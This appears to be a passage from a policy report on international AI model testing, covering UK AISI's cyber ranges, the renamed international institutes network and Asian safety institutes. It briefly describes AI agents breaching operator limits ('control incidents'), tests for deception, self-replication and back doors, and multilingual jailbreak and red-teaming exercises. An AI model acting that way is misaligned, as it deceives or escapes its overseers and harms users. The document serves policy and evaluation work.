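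The result may also understate the danger. The models could have performed better with better supporting software, a bigger budget or a human guiding the agent. AISI also did not measure how much the models could help a human attacker, which would require a test closer to the trials with novices, but with skilled people as the subjects.

AISI expects to test other developers' frontier models on its ranges. The Zero Energy range should still help identify which of them have reached the level of GPT-6 Astra, since GPT-5.6 Sol could not solve it. Success rates on this range are no longer enough to measure models more capable than GPT-6.2 Astra, so AISI would have to compare time and cost or build a harder test.

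## The case for national institutes joined in a network

Under the simplest proposal for international testing, national institutes would keep testing models and share their methods through a loose network, with no new body or treaty. The first argument for this is that testers handle weapons knowledge and unreleased products, and their results can be out of date within months.

### Secrets, staff and trust

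A national institute can use classified material because it belongs to a government that already has it. The National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design of AISI's Zero Energy range, and CAISI can test models in classified settings with specialists from other agencies. An international institute would employ people from many countries and answer to many governments. It would have to do without classified material or limit it to staff from a few trusted countries, who could do the same work in their own national institutes.

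Secrecy has drawbacks for national institutes too. According to GovInsider's *Building resilience against evolving AI risks within the UK government*, Britain's security clearance process is long and restrictive, and can stop experts who haven't lived in the country for long from sharing what they know in classified settings. An international body that gave up classified work could use those experts freely. That trade-off would make sense for testing whether a chatbot is safe in Malay, but not for testing whether it can help with nerve agents.

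National institutes can also hire without first negotiating budgets and posts with other states. The AI Security Institute had more than 30 technical researchers by May 2024, six months after it opened, and Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit it with bringing top technical people into government for less than the private sector pays. GovInsider, however, reports that rigid promotion structures frustrate public-sector staff and that public-sector safety teams grow more slowly than private AI research. A new international employer might pay better, but it would recruit from the same small group of people, some of whom already work at the institutes.

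Developers give AISI their models although no law requires it. *Don't expect mature AI standards until tech is 'more disruptive'* (Hersey, 2025) reports the explanation of AISI's director that companies want to know about any dangers in their software. Cavanaugh and Camilleri write that AISI's tests before release have identified dozens of vulnerabilities. And because AISI can't fine anyone, a developer risks little by giving it access. A body with 40 member governments would have to persuade the same developer that none of them would leak the findings or use them against it.

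Oliver Ilott, AISI's director in 2024, argued that no single institution could deal with every problem AI presents, because the risks depend heavily on context. Digital Watch's *Are AI safety institutes shaping the future of trustworthy AI?* quotes his view that creating such an institution would be "like duplicating government itself". He was describing how Britain should divide the work among its own departments. The argument is stronger against an all-purpose world body, which would have no health or interior ministry to turn to. It has little force against a small international body that only tests models or writes standards.

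### From Seoul to a change of name

Ten countries and the European Union agreed to form the Network at the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024. The countries were Australia, Britain, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Singapore, South Korea and the United States. They signed a statement of intent, not a treaty. Mohanty and Bharadwaj list the Network's purposes as developing best practice, sharing resources for testing, exchanging findings and jointly monitoring particular harms and incidents.

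The International Network of AI Safety Institutes began work in San Francisco on 21 November 2024, with the United States as its first chair. Its *Mission Statement* (2024) names ten members: the institutes or offices of Australia, Britain, Canada, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the United States, plus the European Commission. Kenya had not signed in Seoul, while Germany and Italy had signed but did not become separate members. The membership was unchanged in July 2026.

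In December 2025, after a meeting in San Diego, the members dropped "safety" from the group's name and called it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES). Britain became Network Coordinator. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* attributed the new focus to long-term priorities and the pace of AI development. The new name also suited the US government, which had dropped "safety" from its own institute's name six months earlier, and probably made it easier for the Americans to stay.

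They did stay, and in February 2026 the Network published a list of key practices and open questions on automated evaluations, which are scored by software or another model. NIST, the American standards agency, announced the list in *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas*. AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* looked ahead to that month's AI summit in India.

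The first full guide, NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), followed in July. It is written for third-party evaluators, the firms and non-profits that test models they didn't build, and covers choosing existing tests, running them and finding faults. It usefully separates how a test is marked from how it is set up. Every model must be marked the same way, or differences in scores may reflect the marking rather than the models. Prompts and settings can differ, and testers who want to know the most each model can do should adapt them, because a prompt that suits one model may hold another back. The Network also warns that automation encourages testers to favour abilities that are easy to mark.

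The guide doesn't cover building new tests, interpreting results, red teaming, AI agents, uplift trials or tests of how a model tends to behave. It therefore leaves out most of what made the results on Kimi K3 and Zero Energy informative. The Network took 20 months from its launch to agree on guidance for the easiest kind of test, and it drew heavily on an existing NIST document, AI 800-2. Supporters can fairly answer that a network should work this way, with one institute drafting and the others adopting and improving the draft, but the guide doesn't show that the members can settle anything difficult.

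AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), following a meeting in Seoul that July, sets out plans for further guidance, with particular attention to agents. Three members of the network published papers at the same time. Singapore's covered testing a complete AI system as people use it, and France's advised evaluators with little money to start from the decision that a test will inform. Canada's argued for publishing as much as possible about an evaluation while withholding dangerous details. AISI and CAISI currently differ on what to withhold.

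### What the members have tested together

The Network's joint exercises have mostly been trials of testing methods. In the first, in November 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Meta's open-weight model Llama 3.1 405B on academic knowledge, on several languages, and on whether it invented facts that were missing from a text it was given. They found that small differences in method could change the results, so two governments without common methods could test the same model and reach different conclusions.

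In the second exercise, in early 2025, the members tested whether safeguards work in languages other than English. Developers do much of their safety training in English, so a user may be able to get a forbidden answer by asking in another language. According to the Australian government's *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025), Singapore, Japan and Britain led the work, with Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Kenya and South Korea taking part. They gave two open-weight models more than 6,000 translated prompts on privacy, violent and non-violent crime, intellectual property and jailbreaks. The ten languages were Cantonese, English, Farsi, French, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Malay, Mandarin and Telugu. A language model and human reviewers marked the responses.

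The strength of the safeguards and the reliability of the automatic marking both varied between languages and between types of harm. The uneven marking is a problem for any institute that hopes to test in languages its staff don't speak. Such an institute can translate the questions by machine, but it needs Kiswahili speakers, for example, to judge whether a polite answer in Kiswahili is really a refusal. This joint testing is the clearest case of the members doing together what one institute could not easily do alone. The Australian government's list of participants does not include the United States, whose institute's future was in doubt for much of that period.

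The third exercise, which the AI Security Institute published in July 2025, dealt with agents. Singapore led the work on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and Britain led the work on cybersecurity. The participants used existing public tests and focused on problems of method, such as how to set up an agent's tools. They did not try to rank the models.

Governments learned little from these exercises about whether a new model was dangerous. They learned much more from the joint assessment of Kimi K3, which AISI and CAISI, rather than the whole Network, completed within a week of the model's release. The two institutes had been preparing for such work since April 2024, when they agreed to test models jointly, share access to them and exchange staff. AISI has since made agreements with other governments, including Australia in May 2026 and Germany in June 2026. ADS's *UK and Australia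 pact to address fast-moving AI security risks* describes the Australian agreement as a memorandum of understanding that covers shared findings, joint research and possible staff exchanges.

The most sensitive cooperation happens between pairs of governments that trust each other, while the larger group works on basic methods. Supporters would call this flexible, since Britain can share more with the United States than with Kenya without amending a treaty. But a country can belong to the Network and see very little of what other members share with each other.

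### Best practice first, standards later

Britain wants to take the same gradual approach to technical standards. In its post of 12 October 2026, the AI Security Institute argued that AI had advanced faster than several of the practices developers use to manage risk and oversee their systems. It was especially concerned about risks that now appear during development, before outside testers have a finished model to examine. It therefore offered to agree on good practice with developers now and leave formal standards for later.

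This order makes sense when the subject changes so quickly. AISI's director said in March 2025, according to Hersey's report, that nobody should expect mature standards for today's uses of AI while developers were looking ahead to far more disruptive technology. GPT-6 Astra, for example, got a perfect score on ExploitBench only about two months after AISI and CAISI had used the benchmark to rank Kimi K3. A committee that had spent a year turning that benchmark into a standard would have ended up with a test that could no longer distinguish between the best models.

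The United States took a similar approach the same month with *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), published by NIST, the NSA (the signals intelligence agency) and CISA (the civilian cybersecurity agency). Its ten voluntary practices cover "control incidents", in which AI agents take significant actions without being told to and breach their operator's limits. Developers should prepare technical controls, watch for unexpected activity, keep evidence and shut the activity down. They should check and strengthen containment before restarting the agents. They should also notify the government, coordinate with anyone affected and share information publicly.

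Some developers want this work to become international. OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI*, published in September 2026, called for a mechanism to make national and international standards complement each other, and for common measurements and ways of reporting incidents. OpenAI wanted the United States to lead. Its support makes cooperation more likely, but a company has reasons to prefer standards that it helps to write. Digital Watch notes that critics already worry about industry's influence over the institutes' agendas. Working out best practice with developers before writing a formal standard makes that worry more serious, because the developers' habits may become the starting point for the standard. AISI's best protection is its own test results, which give it evidence that doesn't come from the companies.

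The institutes could share the work of setting standards with other bodies. In *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards*, Fort (2024) argues that the institutes are well placed to contribute because they combine technical expertise with a government's ability to bring people together. Fort compares three groupings: the countries that signed the Seoul declaration, a group that adds China, and a globally inclusive one. Which grouping to use can depend on the standard. Kore and Dhawan, in *The Global Landscape of AI Safety Institutes*, summarise Fort's suggestion that like-minded countries could use the Network to develop standards for how companies manage risk. Under the same proposal, standards for connecting systems might go to an existing committee with broader participation, run by the international standards bodies ISO and IEC, so neither task would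 require a new body.

### Washington's objections to global governance

Any new international body would also need acceptance from the United States, where most of the leading developers are based. Vice President JD Vance set out the Trump administration's position at the Paris summit in February 2025, saying that the future of AI would not be "won by hand-wringing about safety" (quoted by Kore and Dhawan). He argued that excessive regulation could kill a transformative industry just as it was taking off, and objected to foreign governments tightening their rules on American technology companies. He still called for international arrangements that would encourage the technology instead of strangling it.

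The administration was blunter at the United Nations, where Michael Kratsios, director of the White House's science and technology office, told the Security Council in September 2025 that the United States totally rejected all efforts by international bodies to assert centralised control and global governance of AI. He repeated the rejection at the summit in New Delhi in February 2026 and argued that AI could not lead to a brighter future if bureaucracies and central control held back its adoption.

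Part of the case against a central authority is the argument that it would be slow and would tend to restrict what it didn't understand. The rest is about who should decide, which better evidence about risk would not settle. A government that thinks decisions about American technology belong in Washington will object to an international regulator however well it is run.

The objection still allows technical cooperation. The same administration kept its institute in the Network, announced the Network's list of practices and tested Kimi K3 with the British. The strongest practical argument for a network over a new body is that the United States already belongs to the Network and would probably refuse to join a new body. But this argument depends on one administration's position, and a later president could take a different view.

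### Absent countries, different aims and no obligations

The Network covers only 35 of the United Nations' 193 members, even counting every EU state. China, India and all of Latin America are outside it, and Kenya is the only African member. Kore and Dhawan report that critics worry institutes in poorer countries could become token members if they lack money and technical capacity.

Outsiders can still use much of what the members produce. The July guide is public and Inspect is free. Anyone can test a Chinese model without China's permission once its parameters are published, and AISI and CAISI tested Kimi K3 before its parameters were published. But using this work doesn't give a country any say in what the members test. A government worried about bad medical advice in its own language may not get much help from institutes whose first concern is hacking. The Network also can't do much about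 Chinese developers' practices while China is outside it.

The members also have different priorities. The EU's AI Office enforces a law, while CAISI's official tasks include guarding against burdensome foreign regulation of American technology. Britain dropped bias from its institute's work in 2025. Kore and Dhawan describe fears of a two-tier system, with some institutes working only on security and others keeping a broader view of safety.

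Countries can agree on how to measure something without agreeing on how much of it to allow. Two governments can use the same test of hacking ability even if one would ban a model that passes it and the other would buy it. The Network's change of name fits this narrower aim of agreeing on measurement. Mohanty and Bharadwaj expected the Network's success to depend largely on whether frameworks from such different institutes could work together. By late 2026 the members had achieved this for automated question sets but had only begun to do so for tests of agents, which now matter more.

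The objection that the Network places no obligations on its members is harder to answer. In September 2026 the White House asked American developers to withhold new models from AISI until US agencies had finished their own reviews, as Cavanaugh and Camilleri recount. The United States is a member of the Network and the United Kingdom coordinates it, but no Network rule prevented the US from cutting off the UK's institute. AISI regained access after 17 days.

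British MPs pointed out the same weakness in November. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) praised AISI's work but warned that voluntary cooperation doesn't guarantee access to models before release, disclosure of incidents, or action when AISI and a company disagree about whether a model is safe.

Defenders of the Network can reply that a treaty binds only the states that join it, and the United States has made clear that it opposes global governance. National law may be quicker. The Committee lists the lack of statutory powers over model access among ten gaps in Britain's framework, and Parliament could legislate on that without waiting for other countries. But the Committee points out that most of the advanced models come from American and Chinese firms outside Britain's jurisdiction. A British law might make them share a model before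 selling it in Britain, but it would be much harder to enforce against a company that stayed out of the British market or published its model's parameters elsewhere. The Committee wants international cooperation and a convention on AI safety as well as domestic law, and it has asked for evidence on how Britain could help secure a global convention during its G20 presidency in 2027.

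## The AI safety institutes Asian governments already have

Three of the Network's ten members are Asian: Japan, Singapore and South Korea. India has an institute outside the Network, and China has an association of research institutions that acts as a counterpart to foreign institutes. None of the five is publicly known to have tested a frontier model before its release, which is the work AISI and CAISI are best known for.

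The Japanese Cabinet Office's *AISI機能強化の方向性（案）* (April 2026), a draft plan for strengthening Japan's AI safety institute, sorts governments into three groups by their approach. Britain and the United States built the ability to test models themselves, the EU and France rely on law and market rules, and Singapore, Canada and South Korea rely on open-source tools and their research communities. The Cabinet Office wanted Japan to combine the best of all three, but it admitted that the Japanese institute was then doing little except writing guides.

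### Japan: a coordinating office

Japan founded the Japan AI Safety Institute (J-AISI) in February 2024, two months after Prime Minister Fumio Kishida ordered its creation. J-AISI's secretariat is inside IPA, a public technology agency under the economy ministry and the Digital Agency. Twelve ministries and agencies and five public research and technology organisations take part in the institute's work, according to a July 2026 overview by the Japan AI Safety Institute (2026). A council led by the Cabinet Office reviews government policy on AI safety, and a steering committee under J-AISI's director reviews individual projects.

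This arrangement gives J-AISI contacts across the government but makes it slow. In its *National Status Report on AI Safety in Japan 2025* (2026), J-AISI calls itself a "virtual organization" and explains that its members have different rules for handling information and that its layers of governance make a quick response difficult. Such delays would be a serious handicap in testing a new model. AISI and CAISI, for example, had at most a week with the released Kimi K3 before they published their assessment.

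J-AISI's director, Akiko Murakami, is also an executive at the insurance group Sompo, and Digital Watch reports that many other members work part-time while keeping jobs in industry. This gives the institute people who know how companies use AI, but if it begins to judge commercial products, it will need firm rules about who may test which ones.

Most of J-AISI's output so far is guidance for companies. Its two main guides cover what to look for when evaluating an AI system and how to red-team it. It has since added guides on data quality, responding to AI incidents and the job of a chief AI officer. More than 30 organisations have joined its working group on putting safety evaluation into practice, which has subgroups for robotics, healthcare, data quality and conformity assessment (checking whether a product or organisation meets a standard).

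Besides testing, J-AISI works on formal standards. Members of its standards team help run the Japanese national committee that follows the work of the ISO/IEC committee on AI standards, and they chaired the committees that drafted two Japanese standards. If an Asian institute wanted to turn test methods into standards, Japan could supply people who know the procedure.

The best example of J-AISI's technical work is an evaluation tool it released in September 2025, with the source code and test data. The tool turns the two guides into questions and scoring, so a company without specialists can test its own system. In October J-AISI set up a task force of about ten companies to suggest improvements. The Japan AI Safety Institute (2026) lists NTT, NEC and Fujitsu among the members, and warns that a "safe but inconvenient AI" could drive users away and cost too much to run. That concern is reasonable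 for a company choosing a customer-service chatbot, but it has little to do with whether a frontier model can break into a network.

J-AISI says in its annual report that it developed the tool, but the Cabinet Office says that J-AISI hired NEC and others to build a tool for automatically detecting harmful output, apparently the same one, and published it under its own name. J-AISI also supplied other countries with a dataset from the National Institute of Informatics for making Japanese-language models safer. Using contractors and partners isn't improper, but it doesn't build up a team that can test an unfamiliar model.

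The Cabinet Office concluded that J-AISI lacked the resources to build its own evaluation tools or carry out evaluations. The institute had not become the command centre for the national laboratories, where much of the expertise is, and it was not checking models for back doors, deliberate malfunctions or attempts to steer users' opinions. The economy ministry (METI) had reached a similar view in January in *AIセーフティ・インスティテュート（AISI）の抜本的機能強化の推進* (2026), blaming shortages of staff and money.

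Both ministries were asking for a larger institute, so they had a reason to describe the existing one harshly. The Cabinet Office's claim that J-AISI couldn't evaluate models is also slightly overstated, because Japan helped lead the Network's 2025 tests of safeguards in ten languages. But those tests used open-weight models that anyone could download. J-AISI's own annual report, dated a week before the Cabinet Office's draft, lists evaluating the misuse of frontier models as a future task.

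Japan's government intends to expand J-AISI, which had about 30 staff in March 2026, including part-timers. In December 2025 Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi told ministers to aim for 200, about the size of Britain's AISI. The Cabinet Office's roadmap sets lower targets of 60 in the financial year that began in April 2026 and 100 within three years. By J-AISI's count, 60 would match the staff of America's CAISI, but J-AISI would still be less capable because CAISI can call on specialists from the American security agencies.

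The new posts suggest what the larger institute will do first. Japan's Cabinet Office planned to borrow 13 officials from other ministries. Five would work on guidelines for particular industries, data quality and certification, and three on AI security and national security. Three would handle administration, one would deal with foreign institutes and one would survey how people use AI. The government is recruiting researchers separately, but J-AISI reports that limits on public-sector pay have made recruitment harder. In another planning document, the Cabinet Office calls for changes to IPA's pay rules so that J-AISI can offer high and flexible salaries.

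The roadmap calls for building a place to test models and then testing them. The tests would cover, among other things, deepfakes, copyright infringement and help with making chemical and biological weapons. The Cabinet Office wants J-AISI to begin with language models and move on to AI agents and robots. It also wants tests of new products from companies that have signed cooperation agreements with the institute.

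Anthropic signed such an agreement in October 2025. The Cabinet Office's summary covers sharing information and good practice on evaluation, developing tools and benchmarks, and discussing where the technology is going. It doesn't mention access to unreleased models. Japan's governing party has proposed that J-AISI go further and become a body that developers worldwide would ask to test their models before release.

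The cabinet adopted *Japan's Second Artificial Intelligence Basic Plan* (2026) on 14 July 2026, only seven months after its first plan for AI. Jiji Press' *Japan Revises AI Policy Guidelines to Bolster Cybersecurity* (2026) linked the revision to rapid innovation, including the launch of Anthropic's Claude Mythos, and reported that the new plan calls for working with foreign agencies and AI developers to counter cyberattacks.

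J-AISI's purpose will still differ from AISI's. The Cabinet Office's draft says J-AISI should help make Japan the easiest country in the world in which to develop and use AI. One of the three missions under that goal is to prevent threats to life, property and national security. The other two concern the spread of trustworthy products and the competitiveness of Japanese industry.

### Singapore: a university centre with a regulator beside it

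In May 2024 Singapore gave the role of AI safety institute to the Digital Trust Centre, an existing research centre at Nanyang Technological University that worked on technologies for privacy and trust. Singapore AI Safety Institute's *About Us* describes the centre as the designated institute, working in partnership with the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), the country's media and digital regulator.

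The Digital Trust Centre lists four initial areas of work: testing and evaluation, the safe design and deployment of models, content assurance, and governance and policy. Content assurance includes checking whether an image is genuine. The institute is also meant to bring together Singapore's researchers and give the government scientific advice. When it began, it was seeking joint research, exchanges of good practice and training programmes with the British and American institutes, according to IMDA's *About Trust Technologies*.

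Several organisations share the wider job. According to IMDA's *Redefining AI safety* (2026), IMDA and the National Research Foundation fund the Digital Trust Centre, and the digital ministry is responsible for policy. The AI Verify Foundation, a non-profit subsidiary of IMDA, works with companies that test AI products. A foreign government would therefore start with the university to discuss research methods and with the foundation to discuss commercial testing.

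In late 2024, Digital Watch could not find enough public information to assess the Singapore institute's work. There is now more to assess, because the institute helped lead the Network's language tests and led the part of the next exercise on fraud and data leaks by AI agents. The language tests are the most useful example of its work. GovInsider's *Singapore introduces three new AI governance initiatives* describes the resulting report as a collaboration with Japan to make language models safer in different linguistic settings. The work suits Singapore, which has four official languages and neighbours who speak many more.

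The same government announcement covered the Global AI Assurance Pilot, which IMDA and the AI Verify Foundation run. It brings together specialist testing companies and businesses that use generative AI in real products. The testers examine a complete application, such as a hospital's system for summarising patient records, rather than just the underlying model. They can find faults caused by the hospital's data or software, which AISI's tests of the model alone would miss. But they learn little about what an attacker could do with the next frontier model.

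Singapore took this approach further in May 2026. AI Verify Foundation's *Recap of AI Assurance Exchange, ISE and ATxSummit 2026* (2026) describes a new programme, which it calls the first of its kind in Asia, that will accredit private AI testers and set out what good testing involves. According to EDB's *New Singapore scheme to certify firms that test and jailbreak AI systems* (2026), the programme was due to begin by the third quarter of the year and would help companies hire outsiders to find weaknesses in their products before deployment.

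Accrediting testers could cover far more products than a small institute could test itself. Its value will depend on whether the foundation can tell good testers from bad ones, because the companies being tested pay the testers. The institute's research should help the foundation judge testers, but the foundation runs the programme.

The Singapore institute has not published any pre-release test of a frontier model. Being based in a university probably makes it easier for the institute to work with researchers from other countries and publish the results. But it would have to convince developers that their secrets were safe there, and tests that drew on classified knowledge of weapons would need a separate arrangement.

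### South Korea: a testing laboratory in a research institute

South Korea announced its institute around the Seoul summit of May 2024 and opened it that November. The Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute (ETRI), a large government-funded laboratory central to the country's electronics research, hosts it. The institute evaluates AI risks, does technical safety research, and works on policy and international cooperation. South Korea's AI law, in force since January 2026, gives it a statutory basis, which AISI lacks.

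On paper, South Korea's institute is the Asian one most like a testing laboratory. Its staff work inside an organisation that already employs engineers and runs experiments, whereas J-AISI has to rely on its partners for much of that capacity. Japan's Cabinet Office nevertheless groups South Korea with Singapore and Canada, because it sees all three as relying on the wider research community rather than mainly on a powerful government team.

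South Korea took part in the Network's language tests, for which it could supply Korean speakers to check the marking. In these tests, both South Korea and Japan worked with models that were already public. The Korean institute has not published a pre-release evaluation comparable to AISI's work on OpenAI's models.

The United States has signed memoranda with both Japan and South Korea that promote work on industry standards, according to the Cabinet Office. These agreements let the two countries work with the United States directly as well as through the Network. They could make a shared Asian institute more useful, because some members would bring American contacts, or less attractive to Japan and South Korea, because they can already work with the Americans without it.

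### India: a hub with partner institutions

India announced the IndiaAI Safety Institute in January 2025. It is part of the IndiaAI Mission, the information technology ministry's programme to support computing power, research and start-ups. Kore and Dhawan place it in a second wave of institutes, after those of Britain, the United States and Japan.

India's government chose a hub-and-spoke design, in which a small central body coordinates the work and universities and other partner institutions do the research. India has strong technical universities in many cities, and a project on farming advice or a regional language can go to a team that knows the subject. The disadvantage is that if a developer offered a model for a few days of testing, the hub would have to decide which partners could see it, put the same security in place at each of them and combine their findings before the launch.

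The projects supported by the IndiaAI Mission's "Safe and Trusted AI" programme give an idea of its priorities. One, at the Indian Institute of Technology in Kharagpur, aims to detect faked voices in real time. Another looks for gender bias in language models that give agricultural advice, although AISI, the best-known institute, gave up its own work on bias in 2025. These are research projects by partners, however, and there is no published Indian test of an unreleased frontier model.

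India is not a member of the Network, although the Network met in New Delhi in February 2026 alongside the AI summit. According to J-AISI's annual report, the members released their document on automated evaluations at that meeting.

### China: an association that represents several institutions

The China AI Safety and Development Association appeared in February 2025, around the time of the Paris summit. Its Chinese name is closer to "research network on AI development and safety", which describes it better. The participants include Tsinghua University, Peking University, the Chinese Academy of Sciences, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a research body under the industry ministry.

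The association gives foreign institutes a Chinese counterpart to talk to. Before it existed, a British official looking for an equivalent of AISI had to choose among Chinese universities, state laboratories and ministries. Several of its leading figures are well known abroad, and it can send people to conferences and arrange discussions without the formality of talks between governments.

Unlike AISI, which has a single staff and set of tests and reports to one minister, the Chinese association is made up of members that keep their own employees, research programmes and funders. A finding by one member is therefore not automatically the view of the association or the government. Some members, including the Beijing academy and the Shanghai laboratory, also develop models. Their researchers understand the technology well, but they are not independent of it in the way that a government tester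 is.

Some members do serious testing. In July 2025 the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety organisation, published a framework for managing the risks of frontier models. Researchers at the laboratory then used it to test Chinese and foreign models for dangers including hacking ability, help with biological and chemical weapons, deception and self-replication. The list overlaps heavily with AISI's, which suggests that Chinese and British testers could discuss methods without first agreeing on what counts as a danger. The tests were the laboratory's own and don't show that the association can examine a developer's unreleased model.

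In China, the power over releases belongs to regulators. Since 2023, companies offering many kinds of generative AI service to the Chinese public have had to carry out a security assessment and register with the authorities. Much of that process concerns prohibited content, including political content. A model can pass it and still be good at hacking, so the process is a poor substitute for the tests that AISI and CAISI ran on Kimi K3.

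China is not a member of the Network. According to the Japanese government's review, Beijing proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization in July 2025, to be headquartered in Shanghai, and promised support for poorer countries. The association can meet Network members and compare research with them, but it has no part in choosing the Network's exercises or approving its guidance.

### The five arrangements compared

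| Body | Start | Host | Main role | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Japan:** J-AISI | February 2024 | IPA, a public technology agency | Coordinates ministries and laboratories; writes guides | Expanding from about 30 staff towards 60; frontier testing planned |
| **Singapore:** AI Safety Institute | May 2024 | Digital Trust Centre, Nanyang Technological University | Research and test methods | IMDA's AI Verify Foundation announced accreditation for private testers |
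| **South Korea:** AI Safety Institute | November 2024 | ETRI, a government-funded laboratory | Evaluation, technical research and policy | New AI law in force from January |
| **India:** IndiaAI Safety Institute | January 2025 (announced) | IndiaAI Mission, under the IT ministry | Coordinates research by partner institutions | Outside the Network, which met in India in February |
| **China:** AI Safety and Development Association | February 2025 | Shared among member institutions | Represents Chinese researchers abroad | Outside the Network |

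### Missing functions and missing countries

The largest gap in the Asian institutes' work is regular testing of frontier models before release. Japan has the clearest plan to fill it, but needs staff, equipment and developers' agreement. Until such testing begins, Asian governments depend on what AISI, CAISI and the companies choose to tell them about a new American model, much as Britain depended on company briefings before 2023.

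No Asian institute has published results from a demanding cyber range such as The Last Ones, or from a large trial of how much a model helps novices with dangerous biology. A lack of early access to models doesn't fully explain this, because they could run these expensive tests on open-weight models without asking any developer for access.

Another weak point is testing for back doors, which are hidden instructions that make a model misbehave in certain circumstances. Businesses across Asia can download Chinese and American models and build them into their products, and a back door could spread with the model. CAISI is responsible for looking for back doors in the models of America's adversaries. A government in Southeast Asia might want American models examined as well, a task Washington has not given CAISI.

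The existing institutes also answer to their own governments. None has a mandate to test models on behalf of the region or to warn every neighbouring government about a dangerous result. J-AISI has begun to help other countries by taking part in a joint training programme with Japan's development agency and the cybersecurity centre that Japan runs with the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN). The programme doesn't give participants a laboratory where they can send models for testing. The Cabinet Office also wants J-AISI to help bring Southeast and Central Asian countries into international work on AI safety.

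Singapore is the only Southeast Asian member of the Network. Indonesia, Malaysia, Thailand, Vietnam and the Philippines appear to have no national institute that tests frontier models, although ASEAN AI Safe now gives the region a framework for cooperation. Pakistan, Bangladesh and the Central Asian states are also not members of the Network.

Nachiappan (2026) finds in *AI Governance in the Indo-Pacific* that most Southeast Asian countries aren't trying to build frontier models and are concentrating on using AI to raise productivity, improve public services and attract investment. In Indonesia, divided institutions and limited technical capacity also make it hard to coordinate policy. Countries in that position may have little reason to build their own version of AISI, but someone still needs to test the models they use.

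## The case for a shared Asian institute

Most Asian governments have no body that can test an AI model, so researchers in Southeast Asia have proposed that neighbouring countries share the work. In October 2025 the 11-member ASEAN agreed to create an AI safety network called ASEAN AI Safe. It is the nearest thing Asia has to a shared institute, but its planned functions don't include testing models, and there was no public sign by early December 2026 that it had opened.

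### What the proposals ask for

Samantha Khoo of ISIS Malaysia, a think tank in Kuala Lumpur, argued in February 2025 that a regional network would be more practical than a separate institute in every country. Many ASEAN members lack the laboratories, experts and rules for difficult jobs such as auditing a company's private algorithms. Khoo added that governments with little experience of AI may not recognise its harms when they occur.

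Khoo wanted to build the network in phases. Members would first agree on its scope, definitions and guidelines, then run training and pilot projects, and finally set up a permanent network with companies, academics and civil society groups. Khoo's suggested research includes tools for detecting bias and ways to make algorithms more transparent, which is very different from AISI's tests of whether a model can break into a company's network.

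The Khazanah Research Institute (KRI), another Malaysian think tank, put more weight on harms that cross borders. It called for ASEAN members to develop their skills together, monitor AI incidents and share data about them (KRI, 2025). It expected common standards to make AI safer and reduce companies' compliance costs.

The proposal closest to the concerns of AISI and CAISI is *AI Safety Governance, the Southeast Asian Way* (Chua, Tham and Okolo, 2025), from AI Safety Asia, a non-profit founded in 2024, and the Brookings Institution, an American think tank. It recommends that ASEAN members cooperate on research, training and managing catastrophic risks, and that they make their approaches compatible without adopting identical rules. It also lists dangers from frontier models among the problems that national governments should address.

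These proposals all cover only Southeast Asia. AI Safety Asia supports work across the wider Asia-Pacific region, but no government appears to have proposed a single institute for the whole continent. China's proposed World AI Cooperation Organization would be global, and Japan's plan to help its neighbours would extend the work of one national institute.

ISIS Malaysia and KRI both favour a network, and the regional recommendations that Chua and colleagues summarise are about cooperation between existing bodies, so these are not really proposals for a laboratory. The arguments for sharing work apply to a laboratory too, but anyone who wants one still has to explain why a network wouldn't be enough.

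### Languages and local harms

The Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge provides the most direct evidence that Asia needs its own tests. IMDA ran the challenge in late 2024 with Humane Intelligence, an American non-profit. It brought together 54 specialists in subjects such as linguistics and sociology from China, India, Indonesia, Japan, Malaysia, Singapore, South Korea, Thailand and Vietnam. More than 300 other people took part online.

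The participants tried to get culturally biased answers from four models, using both English and their own languages. The models were Anthropic's Claude, Meta's Llama, Cohere's Aya and SEA-LION, which Singapore developed for Southeast Asian languages. IMDA reported that about 69% of the successful attempts were in regional languages and 31% in English.

Those percentages don't show that the models were more than twice as likely to fail in regional languages. If participants made 700 attempts in regional languages and 300 in English, and half of each succeeded, regional languages would account for 70% of the successes even though the models failed at the same rate in both. Comparing the languages requires the success rate in each.

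Even in English, the models gave biased answers to people who knew which stereotypes to look for, which suggests that translation wasn't the whole problem. An American test of racial bias is unlikely to include questions about caste, or about how people in Jakarta regard migrants from other islands, and translating it into Hindi or Indonesian wouldn't add them. The Network's later tests of safeguards in ten languages used translated prompts, so they were better at finding weaknesses caused by language than problems the original prompts didn't cover.

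Participants in the challenge were looking for failures, so their results don't show how often an ordinary user would meet one, and developers have since replaced the models that were tested. The challenge also dealt with bias, so it provides little evidence on whether Asia needs its own tests of hacking or biological weapons. A model's ability to break into a bank's systems probably doesn't depend on whether the bank is in London or Manila.

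Fraud makes a stronger case for regional work because it depends on both language and place. KRI points to the scam compounds of Myanmar and Cambodia, which have adopted AI to automate their work and reach more victims. It cites estimates that the scams cost victims worldwide $18 billion to $37 billion in 2023, and that traffickers had forced more than 200,000 people to carry them out. The loss figures appear to cover all the scams, with or without AI, and KRI doesn't estimate how much AI added.

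No single government can see the whole of such a scheme. The operators may be in Cambodia, the victims in Malaysia and Singapore, and the model's developer in California or Hangzhou. If each government recorded which models the gangs used and how they got past the safeguards, a shared institute could look for patterns and test the same methods on new models. It could do this without early access to anyone's model, but police forces would have to share evidence they often prefer to keep to themselves.

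### Pooling experts and speaking together

Some parts of testing are much more worth sharing than others. Suppose, with invented numbers, that ASEAN wanted to test five models with 600 prompts in each of ten languages. If two native speakers marked each of the 30,000 answers, and each spent two minutes per answer, the marking would take 2,000 hours, or about a year's work for one person. Divided by language, it would take 200 hours, or five weeks' work for one person, so even a small country could do its own share.

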